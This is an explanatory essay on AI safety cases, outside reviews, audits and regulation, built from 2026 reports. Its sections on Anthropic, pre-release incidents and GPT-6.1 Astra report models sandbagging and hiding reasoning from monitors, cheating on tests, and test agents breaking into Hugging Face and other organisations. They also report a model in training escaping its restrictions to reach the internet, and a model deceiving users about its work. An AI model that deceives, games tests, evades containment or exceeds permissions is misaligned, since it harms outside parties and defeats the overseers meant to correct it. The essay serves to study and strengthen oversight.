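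Suppose, using invented numbers, that "moderate" meant a ratio of 5 and "weak" a ratio of 2. A regulator who initially saw a 10% chance that the model had a dangerous ability would lower that estimate to about 2% after moderate evidence, but only to about 5% after weak evidence.

DeepMind's case is stronger because it needs only one of the two abilities to be missing. If the model had a 20% chance of having enough stealth and an independent 30% chance of having enough awareness, the chance of it having both would be only 6%. But one flaw could invalidate both sets of tests. Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind offered no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging, and a model that was sandbagging might well do it on both.

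The review also has limits. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, apart from the company clarifying its main claim before the project began and having a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Some of the documents they found missing may exist inside Google. None of the steps they describe involved testing the model. They were also unsure whether the case had influenced the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind cited the case in the document it published with the model, but later described its approach to this kind of risk as exploratory. The reviewers judged the case as though a deployment decision depended on it, which is a demanding standard for what may have been a research exercise. Their findings don't establish that the model was dangerous. They also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument more explicitly than most developers do.

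### METR's access to Anthropic

METR had much better access when it reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage. Anthropic defines sabotage as actions an AI system takes by itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, the system might plant a hidden weakness in code or corrupt its successors' training data.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerns Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's staff read the unredacted report, a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team and sample data from earlier tests. They also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies.

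The checklist exposed a mistake. Anthropic had first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. This weakened the case, which relied partly on reading that reasoning, because a model under such pressure might learn to leave out its bad intentions. Anthropic revised parts of the report, and by the final version METR's list had fallen from 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones to 3 significant and 9 minor.

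METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4 was very low. Its main dispute was over Anthropic's claim that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly accepted this but thought that simple judgements, such as recognising a test, might never appear in the written reasoning. The model could then behave well during tests without leaving any sign of why. METR didn't think this created a significant risk, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

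### A survey of sixteen employees

Limited ability offered less reassurance about Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR again agreed with Anthropic, this time that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But METR was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how that affected the model's behaviour. In METR's own tests, it had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it hadn't checked the two models in the same way.

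METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence of an upper limit on the model's abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6, with three months of improvements to its tools and scaffolding, could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so, although three had originally called it likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had been answering a different question or had become more pessimistic.

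The same survey was the main evidence in another Anthropic analysis, which argued that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examined the survey question by question. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so sixteen people who each thought there was a 40% chance would have given the same result as sixteen who thought there was a 1% chance. Anthropic had also presented the survey as an exercise in ruling the danger in or out, and in one table it asked employees about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

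Anthropic contacted five employees, one of whom never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. It also pointed out that the danger doesn't depend on full automation. If AI systems did all the engineering and ran and analysed all the experiments, research could speed up enormously even if people still chose its direction.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed partly because of its own test results, and partly because people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. In March, weeks of public use without a major incident had also made METR more confident. A regulator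 deciding whether to allow the release wouldn't have had evidence from public use.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both 2026 reviews, although METR kept the right to disclose that it was reviewing the reports. METR reworded one minor point in the March review to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training, and removed nothing from the May review. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact sensitive details but not block a review. In a report on its model Mythos Preview the same spring, Anthropic promised some outside reviewers the unredacted text and said it would ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

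### Filters that weren't running

Anthropic's February 2026 report also had two sections on chemical and biological weapons, which METR did not review. In August Anthropic disclosed a serious problem in that area. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on any traffic through the platforms where the company collects human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

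Anthropic published its February report during those eleven months. A reviewer could judge from the written argument whether the described filters would be good enough, but would have had to examine the running system to learn that they were off for some of the traffic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the new report, the company revised its earlier rating for help with known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing the gap.

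Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, because its best tests had become too easy for its models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee it, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

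### What one system card rules out

Developers often publish a system card that describes a new model's abilities, safeguards and test results. In June 2026 Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The card uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not crossed CB-2.

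Even the judgement about new weapons was "much less clear" than for earlier models, and Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A regulator would need to know how much less clear, since the wording fits both 90% and 60% confidence. In the earlier pandemic example, where the break-even probability was 0.1%, neither level of confidence would be nearly enough to justify release without safeguards.

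Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had evaluated on cybersecurity. It was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at developing ways to exploit software flaws, but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. For Fable 5, Anthropic made a control argument, relying on filters that detect hacking requests and pass them to Opus 4.8, so that Fable 5 performs about as well as that older model. Mythos 5, by Anthropic's own description, would fail under a literal ban on new dangerous capabilities.

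### How twelve companies' frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria to compare them with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the highest score that any company got on each criterion. A company that copied all of these best practices would score 54%. The gap between the median and this ceiling varied by subject:

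| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Most scored near zero on committing to look for risks that weren't already on their lists.

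The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored companies' written commitments, not what the companies do or how well they do it. A company can therefore get credit for a promise it doesn't keep, and it gets none for careful work it never promised. The scoring also involves judgement, although the researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores. They adapted their criteria from a risk-management framework by Campos and colleagues, which some of them had co-written. One of these, Henry Papadatos, also helped conceive the review of DeepMind's case, so the two critical assessments aren't entirely independent. But METR reached its conclusions separately, and it found important evidence inadequate at Anthropic, the highest-scoring company.

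### Which faults more work could mend

Developers could fix many of these faults quickly. DeepMind could define severe harm, describe the whole system and state who will use it. Anthropic could survey more people, word its questions more neutrally and, as METR suggested, offer an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%. It could also monitor more of its employees' use of Claude Code, its programming tool. It monitored about 10% at the time of the March review, and METR recommended closer to 100%.

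Closer contact would also make reviews faster. Barrett and colleagues noticed many of the problems on their first reading, and they write that closer contact would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing information before spending more time on it. In February and March 2026, METR finished an updated review three weeks after receiving Anthropic's report. That fits within the 30 days Hassabis proposed, but METR had reviewed a similar report a few months earlier, and this one covered only sabotage.

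If companies adopted the best governance practices already in use among them, a typical governance score would rise from 20% to 75%. Doing the same for risk analysis would bring the score to only 39%. The researchers suggest the gap may exist because other industries already offer models for governance, while some methods for analysing frontier AI are still being developed.

Improving the documents won't prove that a model isn't sandbagging, or that a model that fails a test would also fail in real use. Drawing on experience in other industries, Barrett and colleagues argue that tests of a system's outward behaviour can't by themselves give enough assurance for a decision with such serious consequences. They want developers to add evidence about how they build and oversee their models, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. That evidence would help a reviewer judge how careful the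 developer is, but it wouldn't establish an upper limit on what the model can do.

In March METR still thought it was possible to design tests that would set such a limit for current models, though the tests would have to keep getting harder. DeepMind's argument would also need frequent renewal, because some of the abilities that make a model better at stealth are ones developers will try to improve. Planning, creativity and an understanding of what other people know also make a model more useful.

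## Is release the right moment for the proof?

Most proposals would require the proof just before release, on the assumption that a model can do little harm until outsiders can use it. Companies' own rules also tend to focus on released models. OpenAI's legal compliance framework of May 2026 applies to models the company has released, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight.

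### Harm before release

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would be scored.

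At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic had set those tests up wrongly. Scientific American reported that Meta's staff had also accidentally connected a test to the internet.

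OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by isolating its research systems more strictly and pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. But on 20 September a model in training got past the new restrictions and gained limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone still has to notice the problem and give the order.

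None of these incidents was a catastrophe. But a rule that applied only at release would have required nothing of the developers beforehand, and the organisations harmed had never agreed to take part in a test.

### The risk of testing

Good testing makes an escape before release more dangerous. To find out how much a model could help an attacker, testers remove its refusals, give it tools and push it to do its best, and an escape would do the most damage under those same conditions. In August OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had concentrated on internal use and frontier training runs, which it thought were the riskiest, and had not covered all other runs in which a model used tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable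 as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Suppose each test of a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a break-in that costs $2 billion. The expected loss from one test is then $200,000, which is well worth accepting if the test has even a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a release that would have caused a $2 billion loss. But developers test all the time, and after 1,000 such tests the chance of at least one break-in is nearly 10%.

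Testers can reduce the danger by isolating the model, and OpenAI now thinks it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. But an isolated test is less realistic, and the model may more easily recognise it as a test. So a regulator who asks for more realistic tests of dangerous abilities should also ask why the developer expects to be able to contain the model during them. The developer has to answer before seeing the results, based on what it knows about earlier models and how strong its own security is. OpenAI checks its security by having its strongest models try to break out, which is useful but also dangerous.

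### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

Eight days after the September escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Bu Shuqing's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the guidelines in full.

The documentation would cover how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. For training, staff and AI agents would review the data and repair tasks that reward cheating. They would also track whether the model recognises tests, and block the run if it does so beyond a set limit. The automated graders that score the model's work shouldn't see its written reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to hide its intentions there. For containment, the developer would attack its own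 systems to find weaknesses and keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that the developer would run these attacks with versions of the model from partway through training, after a safety analysis of the attacks.

Once the training team has written its safety case, a colleague looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent with an independent view of the risk, and the team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the training run. The leaders responsible for a run would answer for its safety case and any incident, and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that this would count in their performance reviews.

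A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time. If someone found a new problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, the developer would immediately start a prepared plan to pause every affected run. The developer should also be able to trace what it has used a misaligned model for. If Model 2 had graded some of Model 3's training, for example, the developer would need to know which parts to redo.

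OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Making a safety case before training is also difficult because the finished model doesn't exist yet. The case has to be a forecast, which the developer must keep revising during the run.

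Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines are far better than existing practice but not enough to make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that working from a list of risks may miss the one that matters. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. That seems an easy improvement, since a blocked attempt can warn a developer without harming anyone outside the company. A more basic limit is that the people who can veto a training run work for the company conducting it. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, and leave the model's later use inside and outside the company to other rules.

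### How an analysis goes out of date

A safety case holds for a system "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). That context keeps changing after release, even if the developer never alters the model's weights.

Suppose the regulator approved Model 2 with a 1.5 in 100 yearly chance of a $2 billion bank theft, below the limit of 2 in 100. Then someone writes software that lets Model 2 run its attacks, read the errors and try again. Such scaffolding can improve a model's results many times over, as in Barnett and Thiergart's example. A customer might also fine-tune Model 2 on their own code and unintentionally weaken its refusals.

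When a model has longer memory, a filter that examines one request at a time may miss a break-in spread over three weeks, because no single request looks suspicious. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built to work alone for long periods took unwanted actions whose individual steps could look acceptable even though the whole sequence was not.

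Wider access can put Model 2 over the limit with no technical change at all. If the developer starts a free version and four times as many people use it, there may be four times as many attempted thefts. The yearly chance that at least one succeeds is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^4 \approx 0.059$$

or about 6 in 100, which is what the regulator would have expected from the original users with no safeguards.

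A developer can estimate how long its analysis will last by comparing its margin with the rate at which risk is growing. If the risk at release is $R$, the limit is $T$ and the risk doubles every $d$ months, the analysis is good for

$$t = d \times \log_2 \frac{T}{R}$$

months. If Model 2's risk doubles every year as people find better ways to use it, $t$ is about 5 months. Mini, the small version, might start at 0.1 in 100, and its analysis would then last more than four years. OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider updating its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise them if further training or new integrations raise capability or risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Six months would be slightly too long for Model 2 and needlessly short for Mini. (Nobody knows the real doubling time of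 such a risk, and better defences could make it fall.)

### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

New information can also overturn an analysis when neither the model nor its use has changed. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either one. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer, lost access at 9:59 that evening, Eastern time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counts this as a nineteen-day shutdown.

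The cause, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), was a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By this account, the jailbreak gave access only to routine defensive work, which Fable 5's filters blocked as a precaution. Anthropic sets the filters to refuse many harmless requests so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them still won't reach anything dangerous.

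Anthropic said at launch that it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so the risk analysis had allowed for failures like the one Amazon found. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic also said that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, without finding any, but that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Anthropic and the government had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawing the model. Anthropic thought this one was minor because it allowed little beyond what existing models already allowed. The government acted within three days of launch, and its reasoning is known mainly through Anthropic, which had an interest in calling the problem small.

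Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic then proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they work for, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find them.

### Conditions that make an approval lapse

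A score of this kind could go into the safety case itself. Since deployment comes in many types and degrees, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes, a developer could keep its case under review for as long as people use the model, and state in advance what would end it. For Model 2, the approval might lapse if:

- five months pass without a new assessment;
- the number of users doubles;
- any new tool raises its score from 45 to more than 50 of the 100 hidden flaws;
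- somebody finds a jailbreak that works for several kinds of attack and needs little skill;
- the filters or the account monitoring stop covering some of the traffic.

The last condition would have applied during the eleven months when Anthropic's biological filters weren't running on its contractors' chats, if anyone had noticed. Someone has to watch for each condition, and a developer has little commercial reason to look hard.

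The developer should also state in the safety case what happens when it lapses, which needn't mean shutting down the model. The developer could send requests about software security to Model 1 until it finished a new assessment, and most programmers would barely notice. Anthropic already sends Fable 5's blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8 in a similar way. If Anthropic had had a plan like this for Fable 5, the government might have been able to ask the company to use it in June, instead of resorting to controls that took the model away from everyone.

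OpenAI followed a similar course with its long-running model. It let staff use the model in a limited, monitored way, then paused access after seeing failures that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole session. When it replayed some earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity, so it restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so testing has to continue during use. That is reasonable for a model that a few hundred employees use and the company can switch off, but it is harder to justify letting the public find the failures on the same grounds.

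### One gate or several

Most companies with safety policies already test at more than one point. An early edition of METR's comparison found that evaluations typically took place during training, before deployment and afterwards. OpenAI now wants an even earlier check. Under its November proposal for limits on building more powerful systems, the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a system's behaviour. Anews reports that one measure of capability would be perplexity, or how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

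Several checkpoints help most if they fail for different reasons, but their false alarms add up. If each of four independent checks wrongly stops one harmless model in ten, together they stop 34% of harmless models at least once. A wrongful stop during training may last only days, whereas one at release could last months, so the extra stops do less harm than their number suggests. A careful company still bears these delays alone, and OpenAI gave the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. Reviewers may also pass a doubtful model because they expect the next checkpoint to deal with it.

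Requiring a single safety check at release has practical advantages. Reviewers can examine the finished model and its safeguards, which gives them more to assess than at any earlier point. Release also has a date, so a legal duty tied to it is easier to write and enforce than one that begins partway through a training run. A check at this stage can also stop a release. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found it more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to proceed without the user's permission. Customers would have disliked those traits too, so the decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that everybody wanted.

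The case for the gate is strongest for open weights. Anthropic could cut off every user of Fable 5 on the day of the order, which would have been impossible if it had published the weights. The lapse conditions for Model 2 wouldn't mean much either, because its developer couldn't count users or send their requests elsewhere. The release decision therefore has to allow for everything that people will learn to do with the model later. If attackers will find the model useful for $L$ months, the risk at release should be no more than

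$$R \le \frac{T}{2^{L/d}}$$

With the same limit of 2 in 100 and the same doubling every year, a model that stays useful for five years would have to start at about 1 in 1,600. Model 2 would fail by a factor of 24, though it has enough margin to pass for five months on the developer's own servers. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* quotes Demis Hassabis as saying that his proposed review of up to 30 days would apply to frontier models "no matter their country of origin or whether they are open or closed". The review could reasonably be the same length for open and closed models, but it should require a larger margin for open ones.

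For closed models, the choice depends on facts that developers could collect fairly easily. They could record the stage at which each incident happened, including blocked attempts, and report how much harm it did or might have done. If nearly all the serious incidents happened after release, and containment held through a year of attacks by each company's strongest models, extra checks on training would be hard to justify. The incidents of 2026 are evidence for such checks, although they are few and happened before much of the new containment was in place.

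Developers could also rerun the release-day tests on models they released a year ago, using today's tools and scaffolding. If the scores barely changed, one assessment would be enough for most closed models. If they often rose above the level at which the regulator would have refused approval, approvals should expire.

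## What a regulator could verify

Someone outside the company has to check the proof behind an approval, however long the approval lasts. Suppose Mini's developer submits a safety case arguing that Mini found only 2 of 100 hidden flaws and is therefore too weak to help anyone rob a bank. A regulator could check that the developer did the analysis, that it ran the tests as reported, that other testers get the same results, and that the conclusion follows from those results, since it could be wrong even if they are genuine.

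### Four things to check

Documents are mostly enough for a regulator to check that the developer did the analysis. The regulator would want the list of risks, the threat models, the minutes of the release decision and, above all, evidence that the developer set its limit before it saw the results. Interviews with staff also help, because their accounts of the decision may differ from the minutes. But a complete file doesn't show that the analysis was good, since the Nimrod aircraft had a finished safety case when it caught fire.

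To check that the tests happened as reported, the regulator needs the raw logs, a list of every run (including any the developer left out) and some way to confirm that the model tested is the model on sale. It can then rerun a sample. Suppose the developer reports 60 results, 3 of which are wrong. If the regulator reruns 10 at random, its chance of catching at least one of the three is

$$1 - \frac{50 \times 49 \times 48}{60 \times 59 \times 58} \approx 0.43$$

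If the regulator reruns 30 of the 60 results, the chance is 88%. A developer that can't predict which results the regulator will pick also has some reason to be careful with all of them.

But a test can be faulty even when its logs match the report exactly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains several examples. In one biology test, some early versions of the model could work out how many right answers to expect, because the name of a setting included the words "single_true". Astra got full marks on a set of hacking tasks, but in one of them it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded with a different one it remembered. OpenAI also corrected Astra's results on health questions 19 days after publishing them, because it had set the test up wrongly. OpenAI disclosed all of these problems itself, and a regulator that only compared the logs with the report might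 have missed them.

To repeat the developer's tests, a regulator needs the model, and for dangerous capabilities it needs a version without refusals or filters, because these would block the test. If the regulator gets the same score, the developer probably wasn't lucky or dishonest, but both may have made the same mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that standard evaluations limit how much computing an AI agent can use, and that raising the limit changes how capable the agent appears. A regulator that repeated the Mini test under the developer's limit would reproduce any underestimate the limit caused. It would probably do better to repeat the test once and spend the rest of its time on different tests.

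To check the developer's conclusion, a regulator needs the whole argument, a description of who will use the system and with what safeguards, and reviewers who know enough to object. The reviewers don't always need secret information. The outside review of DeepMind's scheming case took four person-months and relied mostly on published documents. But reviewers can't show that the list of dangers is complete or decide how much risk is acceptable. If the developer chose the acceptable level of risk, its conclusion may depend on a premise that nobody else accepts.

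### Access to the model and to its history

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to a system and see its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and fine-tune it. Grey-box access is anything in between. The paper also coins the term "outside-the-box" access for access to information about the system, such as its training methods and data, its source code, and the results of the developer's own tests.

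Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits, in which auditors see only a system's outputs for the inputs they try, are limited because there are too many possible inputs to try them all. Auditors therefore have to guess which ones matter. As far as the public knew when the paper was written, outside audits of the leading closed models had been mainly of this kind. Such tests have missed jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). A developer that knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

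With black-box access, auditors also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If an auditor asks Model 2 for help with a break-in and gets a refusal, he can't tell whether it came from the model or from a filter. The difference matters because someone who stole the weights would get the model without the filter. Fine-tuning, which exposed one of the sandbagging models in the auditing game, also requires more than black-box access.

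*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favorable to black-box testing. It treats black-box access as the necessary minimum for an informative audit, because the results show how the system would really behave and the method works whatever is inside the model. Black-box access also avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Black-box testing can show very convincingly that Mini finds a flaw, but an auditor needs to fine-tune Mini to support the claim that it can't find more.

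Developers worry that auditors with deep access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any process they like on the weights through an interface that prevents copying. Developers could also provide secure rooms for audits and use the kinds of contract that already protect secrets in other audited industries.

Even with complete access to a model, a regulator can learn little about how the developer made it. For example, the regulator would need the training records to tell whether the developer had trained Mini on the regulator's own test. METR needed such information from Anthropic to discover that training might have put pressure on its model's written reasoning.

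### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance that an audit could give, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually weeks; black-box access to several versions, plus the company's written statements | Abilities that take skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
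| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents, samples of logs, interviews | Problems in anything they didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; white-box access to every model and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections, checks on the hardware | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

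Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates. In January 2026 they judged that auditors could already work at level 1 and could reach level 2 by mid-year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if significant investment began soon.

At level 2, auditors would rerun a sample of the company's tests, confirm that the model they examined is the one in use, and verify most or all of the safety case. They would therefore attempt all four checks, but they would assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. In the paper's example of a level 2 finding, auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it had followed its own release procedure. That finding is useful, but it falls well short of showing that the system is safe.

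The higher levels protect mostly against dishonesty and less against ignorance. If Mini's developer is truthful but has failed to think of the right test, auditors could use surprise inspections and tamper-proof logs to confirm every statement it makes, and Mini could still be dangerous. A law requiring level 4 assurance would therefore establish whether the developer is honest, but an honest developer could still be mistaken. White-box access does give level 3 auditors a better chance of finding a hidden ability themselves.

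Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models or might audit them, so they have some interest in a market for audits. But the paper openly acknowledges the limits of audits. It recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and, for now, level 2 only for the most advanced.

### What European law lets the authorities check

The European Union comes closest to having a proof requirement in force. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, and assess and reduce the large-scale risks they pose. Developers who sign the Code of Practice agree to set measurable criteria in advance for which risks are acceptable, and to release a model only if they judge that it meets them. They must also send the EU's AI Office a safety report explaining why they think release is justified. The Code reduces some of the work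 for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

The developer has to argue that its model is safe, and a regulator can read the argument. But the developer writes its own acceptance criteria and doesn't have to wait for approval. If Model 2's developer adopted a limit of 10 break-ins in 100 years, the AI Office could object, but the Code contains no number it could use to prove the developer wrong.

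The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and get access to a model through an interface or its source code, to evaluate it directly or through independent experts. It can require a developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

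These powers are broad enough for all four checks, including repeating tests on a model without its safeguards. But the Commission doesn't have to complete any of the checks before a model is released. A model could be on sale for months while officials assess the argument that it is safe, which is a serious weakness if the developer has published the weights. By early December the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short to show how demanding it will be.

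### American law: mostly disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They must send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including for omitting the summary or making false statements about catastrophic risk. But the law doesn't entitle officials to test a model before release, and a developer that truthfully reported a high risk would have complied.

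*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report whose lead writer is Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the law leaves them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The aim is to produce evidence for later rules, because acting too early might entrench bad ones. The report acknowledges that California will need to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models, so for now the state relies more on what companies claim than on its own checks.

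According to the same report, SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027) and Illinois (SB 315). Both are also mainly disclosure laws and don't require a developer to prove a model safe before releasing it.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern AI certifiers and auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have the attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers, and a certified developer would get some protection from lawsuits over injury or damage. Certification would be voluntary, but the protection would give developers a reason to seek it and to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state and let people report them for misconduct. Neither bill as introduced sets a level of safety that every frontier model must reach.

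In August 2026, the White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models' hacking abilities before the models are widely available. The tests are voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), so a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

A Senate draft would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, describes negotiations over the draft between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. As of mid-September, the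 senators had not published the text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. As Stan describes it, the draft would not require developers to prove a model safe before releasing it.

### How Britain tested Astra

AISI has no power to stop a release, but developers give it early access to their models under voluntary agreements. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, AISI tested how the model behaved during a difficult, simulated hacking exercise. In the scenario, earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models generated the responses from every website and tool, so Astra couldn't harm anyone.

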